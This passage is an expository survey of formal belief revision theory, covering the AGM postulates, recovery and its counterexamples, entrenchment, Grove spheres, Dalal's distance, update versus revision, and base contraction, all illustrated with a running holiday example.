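A listener who accepts an argument has to add something as well as give something up. In the 1970s, Isaac Levi had proposed treating revision as a contraction followed by an expansion. Adding x to K causes a contradiction only if K implies ¬x, so the agent first gives up ¬x and then adds x. The revised belief set is K*x = (K÷¬x)+x. If the contraction is a partial meet contraction, the revision satisfies six postulates, and every operation that satisfies them can be defined in this way.

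| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K*x = Cn(K*x) | The result is a belief set. |
| Success | x ∈ K*x | The agent believes the new information. |
| Inclusion | K*x ⊆ K+x | She believes nothing beyond what follows from K and x. |
| Vacuity | If ¬x ∉ K, then K*x = K+x | If x contradicts nothing, she simply adds it. |
| Consistency | If x is consistent, so is K*x | Only a contradictory input produces contradictory beliefs. |
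| Extensionality | If x and y are logically equivalent, K*x = K*y | The wording of x makes no difference. |

The conjunction of the neighbour's premises, a, is h∧(h→(¬o∧¬p)), which is equivalent to h∧¬o∧¬p, "today is a holiday, and the shop and the post office are closed". The agent believes that the shop is open, so she also believes ¬a and has to give it up before she adds a. By success she then believes both premises, and by closure she believes the conclusion. Extensionality also excludes the agent whose choice of what to drop depends on the order of the premises, since they form equivalent conjunctions in either order.

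Which beliefs she loses depends on the remainders she selects. Suppose her vocabulary also includes r, "it is raining in Lima", about which she has no opinion. Each remainder of K after giving up ¬a allows one situation in which a is true. There are eight such situations, all holidays on which both places are closed, and they differ over d, q (the bicycle is green) and r. When she adds a, she rules out the situations she considered possible before the argument, because the shop is open in all of them. Her revised beliefs are the sentences true in every one of the eight situations that her selected remainders allow.

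| Situations selected | What she believes besides a and its consequences |
|---|---|
| One, in which d is false, q is true and r is true | ¬d, q, r |
| The two in which d is false and q is true | ¬d, q |
| The two in which d is true and q is true | d, q |
| The four in which q is true | q |
| All eight | nothing |

Selecting the situations where d is false and q is true gives the same beliefs as deleting d from her original list. Selecting those where d and q are both true gives the same beliefs as deleting the two conditionals. Someone who sees no reason to prefer either option can select all four situations where q is true and suspend judgement about d, just as Lin's agent gives up both beliefs about the composers.

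### Why both extreme choices fail

In the first row, one of the table's two extremes, the agent selects a single remainder, which minimizes what she gives up in the contraction. After the revision, she believes that it is raining in Lima, although the neighbour's argument has nothing to do with the weather there. If she had picked a situation in which it is dry there, she would believe that instead. In the same way, she ends up with a belief about the answer to every other question.

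A belief set K contains many disjunctions that the agent holds only because she believes one part of them. If she believes ¬a, she also believes "¬a or r" and "¬a or ¬r". A largest part of K that does not imply ¬a has to keep at least one of the two. If it leaves out "¬a or r", adding that sentence would make it imply ¬a, so it already implies r→¬a, which is equivalent to "¬a or ¬r". When she then adds a, the disjunction she kept commits her either to r or to ¬r. Maxichoice contraction, which gives up as little as possible and in 1982 seemed the obvious meaning of minimal change, therefore leaves her with an opinion on every question she can express.

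In the last row she selects all eight remainders and keeps only what they share, which logicians call full meet contraction. She then believes only the argument's premises and their consequences, so she has lost even the belief that her bicycle is green (q). The colour of a bicycle has no apparent bearing on whether the shops are open, but logical closure connects the two. Since she believes ¬a, she also believes q→¬a, "if my bicycle is green, it is not the case that today is a holiday with both places closed". This doesn't imply ¬a on its own, so some remainder contains it, and that remainder can't also contain q. Any other old belief that does not follow from a disappears in the same way. Rescher's strong reading kept what was common to all the largest consistent parts of her original list, and q survived because the list did not contain q→¬a.

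Selecting a single remainder and selecting all of them both satisfy the six postulates, so the postulates do not guarantee sensible revisions. Partial meet contraction avoids the problems of these two extremes only if the selection function picks several remainders but not all of them, and that selection must come from the agent's judgement about which beliefs matter.

Working with the belief set has one advantage over deleting sentences from a list. The agent's sensible fallback, "on working days that are not holidays, the shop is open", is true on every holiday, so it belongs to all eight remainders and survives the contraction whatever she selects. But once she believes that today is a holiday, "on working days that are not holidays, the shop is closed" follows too, because an if-then sentence with a false "if" part is true. Her revised belief set therefore doesn't show which of the two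 she would rely on tomorrow.

### Two further postulates, and premises taken one at a time

The six postulates also do not relate different contractions to each other. Suppose an agent believes that the shop is open (o) and that the post office is open (p). When she has to give up the belief that both are open, she drops o and keeps p. When she only has to give up o, she drops p as well. Each contraction could be acceptable in isolation, but together they are odd, since she can give up o without losing p, as in the first case. Gärdenfors's two supplementary postulates restrict such combinations.

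- Conjunctive inclusion: if x ∉ K÷(x∧y), then K÷(x∧y) ⊆ K÷x. If giving up the conjunction costs her x, then giving up x alone must not cost her anything more.
- Conjunctive overlap: (K÷x)∩(K÷y) ⊆ K÷(x∧y). A belief that survives giving up x and also survives giving up y survives giving up the conjunction.

The agent who dropped p only in the second case violates conjunctive inclusion. Booth and Meyer, in *Belief Change*, treat the selection of remainders as a problem of rational choice, in which one picks the best of the options. A second representation theorem in the 1985 paper makes this exact by showing that a contraction satisfies all eight postulates if and only if its selection function always picks the best remainders according to one transitive relation, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The extreme contractions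 still satisfy all eight postulates. For example, an agent who ranks all remainders equally gets full meet contraction. The next question for the theory was where the ranking comes from.

The supplementary postulates for revision amount to the rule that if y is compatible with K*x, then K*(x∧y) = (K*x)+y. In that case, accepting x and y together gives the same result as accepting x first and then adding y. In the holiday case, the rule does not cover a listener who accepts the argument one premise at a time, whichever premise comes first.

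The agent has no opinion about whether today is a holiday, so if the neighbour begins with h, by vacuity she adds it and still believes that the shop and the post office are open. The second premise, that neither is open on a holiday, then contradicts what she believes. If he begins with the second premise, she adds that too, and because she thinks the shop is open, she concludes that today is not a holiday. Now h contradicts what she believes. The later premise contradicts her beliefs in both orders, so the rule doesn't apply.

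The success postulate protects only the latest input. An agent who has accepted h and then revises by h→(¬o∧¬p) may therefore give up h to restore consistency, and end up believing that the shop is open after accepting every premise of an argument that it is closed. Revising by the conjunction of the premises avoids this because the postulate then protects all of them. The 1985 theory also has no rule for passing from the selection function for K to one for the revised set. Hansson notes in his preview of the volume on Makinson that the AGM model determines the result of a revision but does not coordinate it with the revisions that follow. The theory thus leaves whoever applies it to decide whether to treat an argument as a single conjunction, and this decision can affect the outcome.

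### The dispute over recovery

Recovery is the most disputed postulate, but it is plainly right in some cases. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* gives the example of someone who believes they have money for the cinema, realizes their wallet is at home, and then finds a twenty in a pocket. They regain the belief they had lost, and none of their original beliefs seems to be missing.

Hansson's best-known counterexample to recovery concerns Cleopatra. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son (s) and a daughter (g), and believes both. A knowledgeable friend then tells him that the book is a historical novel, so he gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child, which is s∨g. Later a reliable source tells him that she did have a child. He should now believe s∨g and have no opinion about the child's sex. According to recovery, however, adding s∨g restores everything he believed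 at the start, so he must again believe that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, even though his only source for this is the novel.

The problem begins with the contraction. In a vocabulary that contains only s and g, there is just one situation in which Cleopatra had no child, so there is only one remainder and no choice to make. The reader is left believing s↔g, that she had either no children or at least one son and one daughter, which is a strange belief to keep from a discredited book. When he then learns that she had a child, both s and g follow. A larger vocabulary does not help, because recovery always requires him to keep (s∨g)→s and (s∨g)→g.

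The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another case. Someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal, and then has reason to stop believing that he is a criminal. She gives up both beliefs but keeps "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer", as recovery requires. When she hears that George is a shoplifter, she infers that he is a criminal, and therefore a mass murderer.

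Makinson replied in 1997 that the theories in such examples are "clothed". The reader's beliefs come with information about what justifies them, namely that s and g rested only on the book and that s∨g rested only on s and g. The belief set itself is just a collection of sentences and doesn't include this information. Makinson holds that recovery remains appropriate for a "naked" theory, which has no information about reasons. This seems correct for naked theories. If the reader believes (s∨g)→s and nothing marks it as a by-product of s, he has no reason to discard it when he gives up s∨g, since it doesn't help to imply that Cleopatra had a child. But people usually know, at least roughly, why they believe things, so the defence applies to few actual believers.

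A defender could also redescribe the example. The inclusion postulate does not allow the reader to learn anything during a contraction, but he learned that the book is a novel. If he had believed it to be a work of history, the change is a revision by the sentence "the book is a novel", and this revision can leave open whether Cleopatra had a son, a daughter, both or neither. When he then learns that she had a child, he rules out only the last possibility. Recovery does not apply, because he never performed a bare contraction by s∨g. On this view, the counterexample shows that people seldom contract without also learning why, which makes recovery less harmful but also less useful.

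Logicians have looked for a milder safeguard against unnecessary loss. One candidate, core-retainment, lets the agent discard a belief y only if y contributes to the implication of x, meaning that some belief set contained in K does not imply x but would if y were added. On belief sets this condition implies recovery, although it sounds weaker. Suppose that y is any belief in K and that the agent discards x→y. Then some belief set without x would imply x if x→y were added, so that set contains (x→y)→x. But this sentence is equivalent to x in classical logic, so the set contains x, which is a contradiction. The agent therefore has to keep every such x→y, and adding x restores every original belief.

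Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco (2000) studied severe withdrawal, which avoids recovery by keeping only the beliefs that the agent holds more firmly than the one she gives up. This removes too many beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, for at least one of these beliefs, giving it up means giving up the other too. Finding a plausible contraction for belief sets that does without recovery is still an open problem. One way to avoid this problem is to contract an explicit list of beliefs instead of everything that follows from the list.

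Recovery makes no difference to what a listener believes after she accepts an argument. When she contracts by ¬a, recovery requires her to keep ¬a→y for each old belief y. Once she adds a, all these sentences follow from a, because their "if" part is false. Any contraction that satisfies the other five postulates therefore leads to the same revision as some contraction that satisfies all six, a result that goes back to Makinson's 1987 paper on the status of recovery.

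The lack of recorded reasons does affect her if the neighbour admits that he misread the calendar. She accepted the premises as well as the conclusion, but her revised belief set does not record that she inferred from the holiday that the shop and post office are closed. When she gives up h, all eight postulates allow her to keep ¬o and ¬p, because it is logically possible for both places to be closed on a day that is not a holiday.

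## 1984 to 1992: ranking beliefs and measuring distance

The 1985 theory requires an agent to prefer some remainders to others, but people rarely have opinions about remainders, which are vast collections of sentences. They do have opinions about single beliefs. Most people, for example, would doubt a train timetable before they doubted the multiplication table. Gärdenfors discussed such judgements in 1984 in "Epistemic importance and minimal changes of belief", and in 1988 he and Makinson developed them into a theory of contraction.

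### Entrenchment

One sentence is more entrenched than another if the agent would be more reluctant to give it up. Entrenchment differs from confidence, because Gärdenfors treats every sentence in a belief set as certain, though some are more useful than others for planning, research or reasoning in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ranking comes from explanatory power and informational value, so an agent should normally give up a single fact rather than a law of nature.

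Gärdenfors and Makinson ranked beliefs by entrenchment without assigning them numbers. They wrote x ≤ y for "y is at least as entrenched as x" and x < y for "y is strictly more entrenched than x". The ranking has to meet five conditions.

| Condition | In symbols | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z | The comparisons form a ranking. |
| Dominance | If y follows from x, then x ≤ y | She cannot give up y without giving up x as well. |
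| Conjunctiveness | x ≤ x∧y or y ≤ x∧y | To give up "x and y", she only has to give up one of them. |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, x ∉ K exactly when x ≤ y for every y | Sentences she doesn't believe rank lowest. |
| Maximality | If y ≤ x for every y, x is a logical truth | Only sentences she can never give up rank highest. |

The first three conditions imply that she can compare any two sentences. By conjunctiveness, at least one of x and y ranks no higher than x∧y, and by dominance, x∧y ranks no higher than either of them. Transitivity then puts x and y in order. The conditions also imply that a conjunction ranks level with the lower-ranked of its two parts. Probabilities don't follow this rule, since two independent claims that are each 90% likely have only an 81% chance of both being true.

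To contract by a sentence x that is not a logical truth, the agent keeps a belief y exactly when x < x∨y. Since x∨y is equivalent to "if x is false, y is true", she keeps y when she is more attached to that conditional than to x.

Suppose again that she believes only d (today is an ordinary working day), d→o (if so, the shop is open) and what follows from them, and that she has to give up o. She compares two of her beliefs:

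- "If the shop is closed, today is an ordinary working day", which decides whether d survives.
- "If the shop is closed, today is not an ordinary working day", which is equivalent to d→o and decides whether d→o survives.

Together, d∨o and d→o are equivalent to o, so o ranks level with the lower of the two. When she gives up o, she keeps d if d∨o ranks higher, keeps d→o if d→o ranks higher, and loses both d and d→o if they tie.

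The rule satisfies the AGM postulates. Closure holds because of how conjunctions rank. If the agent keeps y and z, then x∨y and x∨z both rank above x, and so does their conjunction, which is equivalent to x∨(y∧z). She therefore keeps y∧z and, by dominance, everything that follows from it. Success holds because x∨x is equivalent to x and can't rank above it. Recovery holds because x∨(x→y) is a logical truth and ranks above x by maximality. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that every ranking that meets the five conditions yields a contraction that satisfies all eight postulates, and that every such contraction comes from such a ranking. To recover the ranking, one asks the agent to give up x∧y and sees whether she drops x, y or both.

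Under the rule, once she accepts the premises (a) of the neighbour's argument, she believes y if a→y is more entrenched than ¬a. She already believes both a→d and a→¬d, because she thinks a is false. Whether she ends up believing d or ¬d depends on which of these ranks higher. So besides the four sentences on her list, she also needs to rank conditionals about a holiday on which everything is shut, and nobody is likely to have such a ranking ready. She might even rank d→o above d and still give up d→o. Rott later used this kind of case, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, against the advice to retract the least entrenched belief.

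Alchourrón and Makinson had used a ranking differently in 1985, in a method they called safe contraction. They blamed the lowest-ranked members of each minimal set of beliefs that implies x, and counted a belief as safe if it was never blamed. Gärdenfors reports that Rott proved the two approaches equivalent, although Alchourrón and Makinson had conjectured otherwise.

### Spheres of possible worlds

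Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, replaced remainders with possible worlds. Like the situations in the earlier examples, a possible world settles whether each sentence in the language is true. The holiday example has five simple sentences (d, o, p, q and h), so it has 32 worlds. The agent initially considers two of them possible. In both, today is an ordinary working day, the shop and the post office are open, and her bicycle is green. They differ only in whether today is a holiday.

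Grove arranges possible worlds around an agent's beliefs in sets called spheres, an idea David Lewis had used in 1973 to analyse counterfactual conditionals. Peppas and Williams (1995) state Grove's conditions in *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change*. Of any two spheres, one contains the other. The innermost contains exactly the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs, and the outermost contains every world. For any consistent sentence x, there is a smallest sphere that contains a world where x is true. To revise by x, the agent takes that sphere and believes whatever holds in all of its worlds where x is true.

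Suppose the second sphere adds every world in which today is not an ordinary working day and the bicycle is green, and the third adds the rest. The neighbour's premises are first true in the second sphere, in a single world, where ¬d and q hold, so the agent gives up d and keeps both conditionals. The spheres also give her entrenchment ranking, because a belief is more entrenched the farther out the nearest world where it is false. The belief d is first false in the second sphere, while the conditionals and q are first false in the third.

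Her revisions satisfy the AGM postulates. Success holds because the new belief x is true in every world she selects. If x is compatible with her old beliefs, the innermost sphere contains x-worlds, so she adds x without giving anything up, as inclusion and vacuity require. Equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, so the wording of x makes no difference. For the supplementary postulates, suppose that y is true in some of the nearest x-worlds. Those worlds are then exactly the nearest worlds where x and y are both true, so accepting the conjunction gives the same result as accepting x and then adding y.

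Conversely, one can reconstruct the spheres from any revision operation that satisfies all eight postulates. With a finite vocabulary, some sentence is true in only two chosen worlds, u and v. World u counts as at least as near as v if it survives revision by that sentence, meaning that the revised beliefs leave it possible. The supplementary postulates make this relation transitive. Suppose u is at least as near as v, and v is at least as near as w, and consider revision by a sentence true only in these three worlds. If u did not survive, v or w would. If v survived, it alone would survive a revision that allowed only u and v. If only w survived, it alone would survive a revision that allowed only v and w. Both cases contradict the assumptions, so u survives. It therefore also survives a revision that allows only u and w, which makes it at least as near as w.

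Priest and Tanaka (1997), in *On an Error in Grove's Proof*, found that Grove had wrongly assumed that a set of worlds can always be recovered from the sentences true in all of them. This can fail when the vocabulary is infinite. For example, if one world is removed from the set of all worlds, the only sentences true in every remaining world may be logical truths, which are true in the removed world too. The theorem still holds, because the proof works if it uses the original set of worlds throughout.

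Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *Propositional Knowledge Base Revision and Minimal Change*, adapted the idea to belief bases. They replace a base with the conjunction of its members and give each conjunction a ranking of worlds, with ties allowed. Konieczny's *Dynamics of Beliefs* states their requirements, which are that the worlds where the whole base is true rank equally and ahead of all others, and that equivalent bases get the same ranking. The revised base is true in exactly those worlds that rank best among the ones where the new information is true.

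This matches the AGM postulates for the same reasons that Grove's spheres do, since a ranking with ties is a set of nested spheres. Katsuno and Mendelzon needed only six postulates, because one of theirs combines inclusion with vacuity and a finite formula makes closure unnecessary. But conjoining the agent's beliefs into one formula loses how she wrote them down, so replacing the two conditionals with d→(o∧p), which changed the result of counting sentences, cannot change the result here.

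### Dalal's distance

These theorems guarantee that some ranking of worlds lies behind every revision that satisfies the postulates, but they do not determine which ranking to use. Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, proposed one that needs no judgement from the agent. It ranks worlds by distance, the smallest number of simple sentences whose truth values must be reversed to reach a world from one the agent considers possible. To revise her beliefs, the agent makes every possible single reversal in each world she considers possible. If the new information is true in any of the resulting worlds, she believes whatever those worlds have in common. Otherwise she allows one more reversal, and so on.

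In the holiday case, ignoring r, the rain in Lima, the new information is true in four kinds of world. Making h true doesn't require the agent to give up any beliefs, because it already considered a holiday possible.

| World with h true and both places closed | Simple sentences reversed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| d and q true | o, p | 2 |
| d false, q true | o, p, d | 3 |
| d true, q false | o, p, q | 3 |
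| d and q false | o, p, d, q | 4 |

The first world is the nearest, so the agent keeps d and gives up o and p. In that world, today is an ordinary working day and both places are closed, so both conditionals are false. Counting the sentences removed from her list gave the opposite answer, that she should give up d. Both are reasonable ways to measure a minimal change.

They disagree because Dalal's distance doesn't count broken rules. An agent who follows it never gives up a belief in a simple sentence that the new information doesn't mention. In any world where the information is true and d is false, making d true leaves the information true and brings the world one step closer to what she believed. She can therefore never infer from closed shops that today is not a working day. Adding the rule h→¬d, that holidays are not working days, doesn't help. She now begins with h false, so the distances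 become 3 with d and 4 without it, and she drops the new rule as well.

One remedy is to protect the rules by treating them as part of the new information. If the two conditionals are protected, the first and third worlds in the table drop out, and the nearest one left has d false. Dalal suggests using the same approach to find faults in a machine, protecting everything except the assumptions that its components work normally. The method then returns only the diagnoses with the fewest faulty components. If either one faulty component or three others could explain the problem, it returns only the first diagnosis, while Reiter's method returns both. But someone has to decide which beliefs to protect, and that decision ranks the beliefs in two levels.

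Dalal wanted a measure that doesn't depend on wording or arbitrary choices. Suppose a database records that Smith and Jones will both attend a meeting, and we then learn that at least one of them will be absent. By Dalal's measure, exactly one will attend. The method of Fagin and colleagues gives the same result if the database stores each person's attendance as a separate entry. If a single entry records that both will attend, their method deletes it, leaving open the possibility that neither will come. Dalal's measure gives the same result in both cases, and also satisfies the AGM postulates.

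The result still depends on which sentences count as simple. Suppose the agent's language replaces d with the simple sentence n, meaning "the shop is open exactly when today is an ordinary working day". She can still express everything she could before, since d is equivalent to n↔o. At first n is true. If both places are closed and today is not a working day, n remains true and only o and p change, for a distance of 2. If today is a working day, n also becomes false and the distance is 3, so she now gives up d. Calling d natural and n artificial requires a judgement about which facts are basic, and that judgement can't be made by counting.

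### Learning about the world and keeping up with it

Ranking worlds also helps to separate revision from update, which records a change in the situation itself. Katsuno and Mendelzon drew the distinction in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) and argued that no single set of postulates can suit both.

Gärdenfors illustrates it with an example from Marianne Winslett. An agent knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If she sees the book there, she should conclude that the magazine is not. If she instead learns that a robot has just put the book on the table, that is also compatible with her beliefs, so by vacuity she would again add it and conclude that the magazine is not there. But the robot did nothing to the magazine, which may have been on the table all along.

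For an update, she considers each world separately. If the book was already on the table, nothing changes. If the magazine was there, the nearest world that contains the robot's result has both on the table. She therefore believes that the book is on the table and has no view about the magazine. Revision selects the new worlds closest to her old beliefs as a whole, while update moves each old world to its own nearest successors. Peppas and Williams prove that one can obtain every update operation by revising each world separately and keeping what the results have in common. Update cannot repair a contradiction, because inconsistent beliefs leave no worlds to move.

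The neighbour's argument calls for revision, since he is telling the agent what kind of day it already was. The postulates for update may not suit every change in the world. *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) finds that they rest on several strong assumptions. For example, one postulate requires no change if the agent's beliefs already imply the new sentence. Suppose she sees a coin lying heads up, and someone then tosses it without her seeing the result. She learns only that it now shows heads or tails. She already believed that, so the postulate requires her to go on believing it shows heads. Herzig and Rifi (1999), in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, tested a range of update operations and found only two satisfactory.

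### Where the ranking comes from

The representation theorems turn the question of which beliefs to give up into the question of how to rank them. *Preferential Belief Change Using Generalized Epistemic Entrenchment* (Rott 1992) describes the basic idea this way: A is less entrenched than B if someone forced to give up one of them would give up A. If the ranking only records such choices, it ensures that they are consistent with one another, but it cannot explain why she gives up A or show that she is right to. A ranking meant to guide her choices must be based on something other than those choices.

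Researchers have used explanatory power to rank beliefs. *Entrenchment of Knowledge Types* reports that Foo and Rao (1988) gave physical laws the highest entrenchment, which may work especially well for reasoning about a changing world. Later experiments tested whether ordinary people also protect rules over facts.

But explanatory power fits badly with dominance. "All copper conducts electricity" explains more than "if this wire is copper, it conducts electricity", yet dominance forbids ranking the law higher because the law implies the claim about the wire. A defender of dominance can reply that entrenchment measures how much one loses by giving up a belief, and that giving up the claim about the wire means giving up the law too. This reply is sound, but it means that one cannot infer a belief's entrenchment directly from how much it explains. Klee goes further in *Problems with formal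 models of epistemic entrenchment as applied to scientific theories*, arguing that three of the proposed postulates give bizarre results for scientific theories.

Comparability is also a strong requirement. Five simple sentences can be combined into more than four billion sentences that differ in meaning, and the agent has to be able to compare any two of them. A ranking of the 32 worlds settles all these comparisons, but even that is a lot to ask. Someone may have no idea whether she would sooner give up a belief about Roman history or one about her neighbour's job. This is different from finding them equally entrenched, because a little more evidence for one of them should break a tie but may still leave her unable to compare them.

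Lindström and Rabinowicz accept that several revisions may be equally reasonable. They generalize Grove's model so that revision relates a belief set to several possible results instead of assigning it exactly one. The agent may then drop d or the conditionals, and she does not have to suspend judgement between them. This is more realistic, but a program that has to act on one set of beliefs needs some further way to choose. Even a complete ranking can guide only one revision unless the theory also includes a rule for changing the ranking afterwards. Later work took up this problem.

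Levi thought the goal should be to minimize the loss of valuable information, not of information in general. In *The Fixation of Belief and Its Undoing* (1991), he treats contraction as a decision in which the agent compares the whole belief states she could retreat to by how well each would serve her inquiries. A larger belief state is never less valuable than a smaller one it contains, but it may be no more valuable, so she can discard some beliefs without losing valuable information.

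This helps with the reader of the novel about Cleopatra. Recovery made him keep the odd belief that she had either no children or both a son and a daughter, and Levi would let him discard it because it is of no use to him once he distrusts the book. In the holiday case, the choice depends on what the agent wants to know. If the conditionals reflect regular opening hours, a resident who relies on them every week loses more by giving them up than by giving up d, while a visitor leaving that evening may lose little either way.

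On this view, two people with the same beliefs can rationally give up different ones in response to the same argument because they are pursuing different questions. That seems right for scientists choosing which hypothesis to keep working with. It is less convincing when the question is what day it is, since the resident's need for reliable opening hours is not evidence that today isn't a working day. Levi would answer that before the argument she was certain of both d and the conditionals, so evidence could not favor one over the other, and that she can investigate the date once she stops taking it for granted.

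## 1989 to 1999: revising an explicit list of beliefs

Logical closure caused several of the difficulties with belief sets. It left the reader of the Cleopatra novel with a belief he had no reason to keep, and it made a belief about the colour of a bicycle depend on whether the shops were open. Between 1989 and 1991 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, the German computer scientist Bernhard Nebel and the logician André Fuhrmann developed theories that first change the agent's explicit list of beliefs, called her belief base, and then derive its consequences.

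### Two lists with the same consequences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's list contains those two claims. Bob's list contains the claim about the party and the claim that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. The lists have the same consequences, so Abe and Bob have the same belief set. When they learn that the party will not support the subsidy, each removes the claim about the party from his list. Abe still believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy, but Bob concludes that she will not.

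A defender of belief sets can get the same results by giving Abe and Bob different selection functions. But then only the selection functions distinguish the two men, and these functions range over vast sets of sentences that neither man has considered. The lists show the difference directly, because an agent holds each listed sentence independently of her other beliefs and keeps a derived belief only as long as something on the list implies it.

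Revising a list avoids the trouble with recovery, the postulate that adding a belief back restores everything lost with it. If a reader's list says that Cleopatra had a son and that she had a daughter, he must delete both sentences to stop believing that she had a child. If he later learns that she did have a child, he adds that sentence and has no view about the child's sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia adapts another case from Levi. Someone believes that a coin was tossed and landed heads, and wants to consider how it would have landed if it had been tossed. She removes the belief in the toss, which also removes heads, and then puts the toss back. With a belief set, recovery brings back heads too, while a list leaves the question open, as it should.

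Lists also make repeated changes easier, and *In defense of base contraction* (Hansson, 1992) presents this as their most important advantage. When the neighbour admits to misreading the calendar, the agent deletes h from her list and thereby also loses the belief that the shop is closed. The AGM postulates did not require her to give up that second belief.

### Foundations and coherence

Dividing beliefs into basic and derived ones is related to an older question, whether a rational person has to know why she believes what she does. In a foundations theory, she may hold a belief only while she has a satisfactory reason for it. Doyle's 1979 program is the standard example. In a coherence theory, she may keep a belief as long as it fits with her others, wherever it came from.

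Harman defended a coherence theory in *Change in View* (1986). As Richard Feldman explains in a 1989 review of the book, Harman argued that people usually cannot remember their original reasons for their beliefs and should not try to, because storing those reasons would clutter their minds. A foundations theory would therefore tell them to abandon most of their beliefs. Harman's rule is that people should give up a belief only if they positively believe that their reasons for it were no good.

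Harman also wanted changes to be minimal, and he counted the explicit beliefs added as well as those dropped. In the holiday case this can produce a tie. Dropping the two conditionals is two changes. Dropping d is one change, but it becomes two if the agent also explicitly concludes ¬d. He thought people should add a belief only if they care whether it is true, so the size of the change depends on whether the agent cares about the date.

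Gärdenfors (1992), in *The dynamics of belief systems*, first published in 1990, also argued for coherence. He held that keeping track of sources takes far more effort than it is worth, since people seldom have to withdraw a justification, and that a ranking by entrenchment can largely replace recorded reasons. Suppose an agent believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and therefore that Oscar is wearing his hat. If she gives up the belief that it is raining, she keeps the belief that he is wearing his hat only if she is more attached to "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat" than to "it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat". So if rain is Oscar's only reason to wear a hat, the ranking can reflect this, and she gives up both beliefs.

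Doyle answered these points in *Reason maintenance and belief revision*. A useful program need not forget its reasons as people do. The foundations approach also allows conservatism, since a program can count the fact that nobody has directly challenged a belief as a reason for it, and will then behave as Harman recommends. Updating beliefs from recorded reasons takes at most cubic time in the number of beliefs involved, provided that no reason depends on the absence of a belief. An entrenchment ranking can be exponentially larger than the agent's list of beliefs, and it would need updating whenever her reasons changed. A fixed ranking also cannot express a rule such as "change as few beliefs as possible", because the number of other beliefs given up along with a given one varies from case to case.

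Doyle also points out a gap in the reconstruction of reasons from entrenchment. Gärdenfors discusses a definition from Wolfgang Spohn, on which one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second. Under this definition, two beliefs can be reasons for each other even if nothing else supports either of them.

Feldman thought that Harman had overlooked a middle position. A person who has forgotten how she learned who governs New York still has a reason to trust her memory, because her beliefs about prominent politicians are generally right. But if she believes that next Sunday will be sunny without a forecast or any such general reason, her belief is unjustified even if nothing counts against it. This position seems more plausible than either theory. Even Gärdenfors's paper opens with a case that requires some record of sources. Someone who discovers that a measuring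 instrument is faulty has to know which beliefs came from it to know which to give up.

A belief base does not fit neatly into either a foundations theory or a coherence theory. It separates basic from derived beliefs, as a foundations theory does, but it contains no reasons for the basic ones. Logical closure does not make a belief set coherent in any useful sense either. Under closure, someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France also believes that either Paris or Rome is, but nobody would call this extra belief support for the first. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) proves that four theses commonly associated with coherentism are incompatible with logically closed beliefs, and suggests that justification depends on coherence among the beliefs that are not derived.

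### Remainders and kernels of a list

Partial meet contraction works on a list much as it does on a belief set. The agent finds the remainders, selects some of them and keeps the sentences they share. She has to check what each part of the list implies as well as what it contains. Suppose her list is x, x∧y, x∨y and x↔y, and she wants to give up x. Deleting x and x∧y is not enough, because the other two sentences together imply x. The remainders are therefore {x∨y} and {x↔y}.

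In the holiday case, the agent's list is d, d→o, d→p and q. To add a, the conjunction of the neighbour's premises, without contradiction, she first contracts by ¬a. The remainders are {d→o, d→p, q} and {d, q}. She gives up d if she selects only the first, or both conditionals if she selects only the second. If she selects both remainders, she keeps only the belief they share, q.

The method in Nebel's *Syntax-Based Approaches to Belief Revision* (1992) keeps what follows from every remainder, while Hansson's keeps the sentences that appear in every remainder. When Smith and Jones cannot both attend the meeting, the remainders of a list with separate entries have no sentence in common. But both imply that Smith or Jones will attend, so Nebel's method keeps that belief and Hansson's loses it. The methods agree in the holiday case because any sentence that follows both from d and from the pair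 of conditionals is a logical truth, so only q and its consequences remain.

Kernel contraction, which Hansson introduced in 1994, starts from the conflicts, or kernels. A kernel for x, or x-kernel, is a part of the list that implies x and has no smaller part that does. Fermé, Saez and Sanz formally define an incision function, which selects only sentences that belong to kernels and at least one from each non-empty kernel. The agent removes exactly those sentences. Kernel contraction generalizes safe contraction by allowing any selection that meets these conditions, not just one derived from a ranking. It is also more permissive than Reiter's minimal hitting sets, because an incision may select more sentences than necessary.

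The two methods satisfy almost the same postulates. Here B is the list, B÷x is what remains of it after the agent gives up x, and y is a sentence on the list.

| Postulate | Condition | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Unless x is a logical truth, B÷x does not imply x. | both |
| Inclusion | B÷x ⊆ B | both |
| Uniformity | If exactly the same parts of B imply x as imply z, then B÷x = B÷z. | both |
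| Relevance | If the agent removes y, some B′ with B÷x ⊆ B′ ⊆ B does not imply x but would if y were added. | partial meet |
| Core-retainment | If the agent removes y, some B′ ⊆ B does not imply x but would if y were added. | kernel |

Hansson proved that an operation on a list is a partial meet contraction exactly when it satisfies success, inclusion, uniformity and relevance. Replacing relevance with core-retainment gives exactly the kernel contractions. Relevance implies core-retainment, so every partial meet contraction is a kernel contraction, but some kernel contractions are not partial meet contractions.

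### When has a belief been removed without a reason?

Relevance and core-retainment both express the idea that an agent should remove no belief without a reason. When an agent removes y so that the list no longer implies x, core-retainment requires only that y help some part of the original list to imply x. Relevance also requires that part to include everything the agent keeps.

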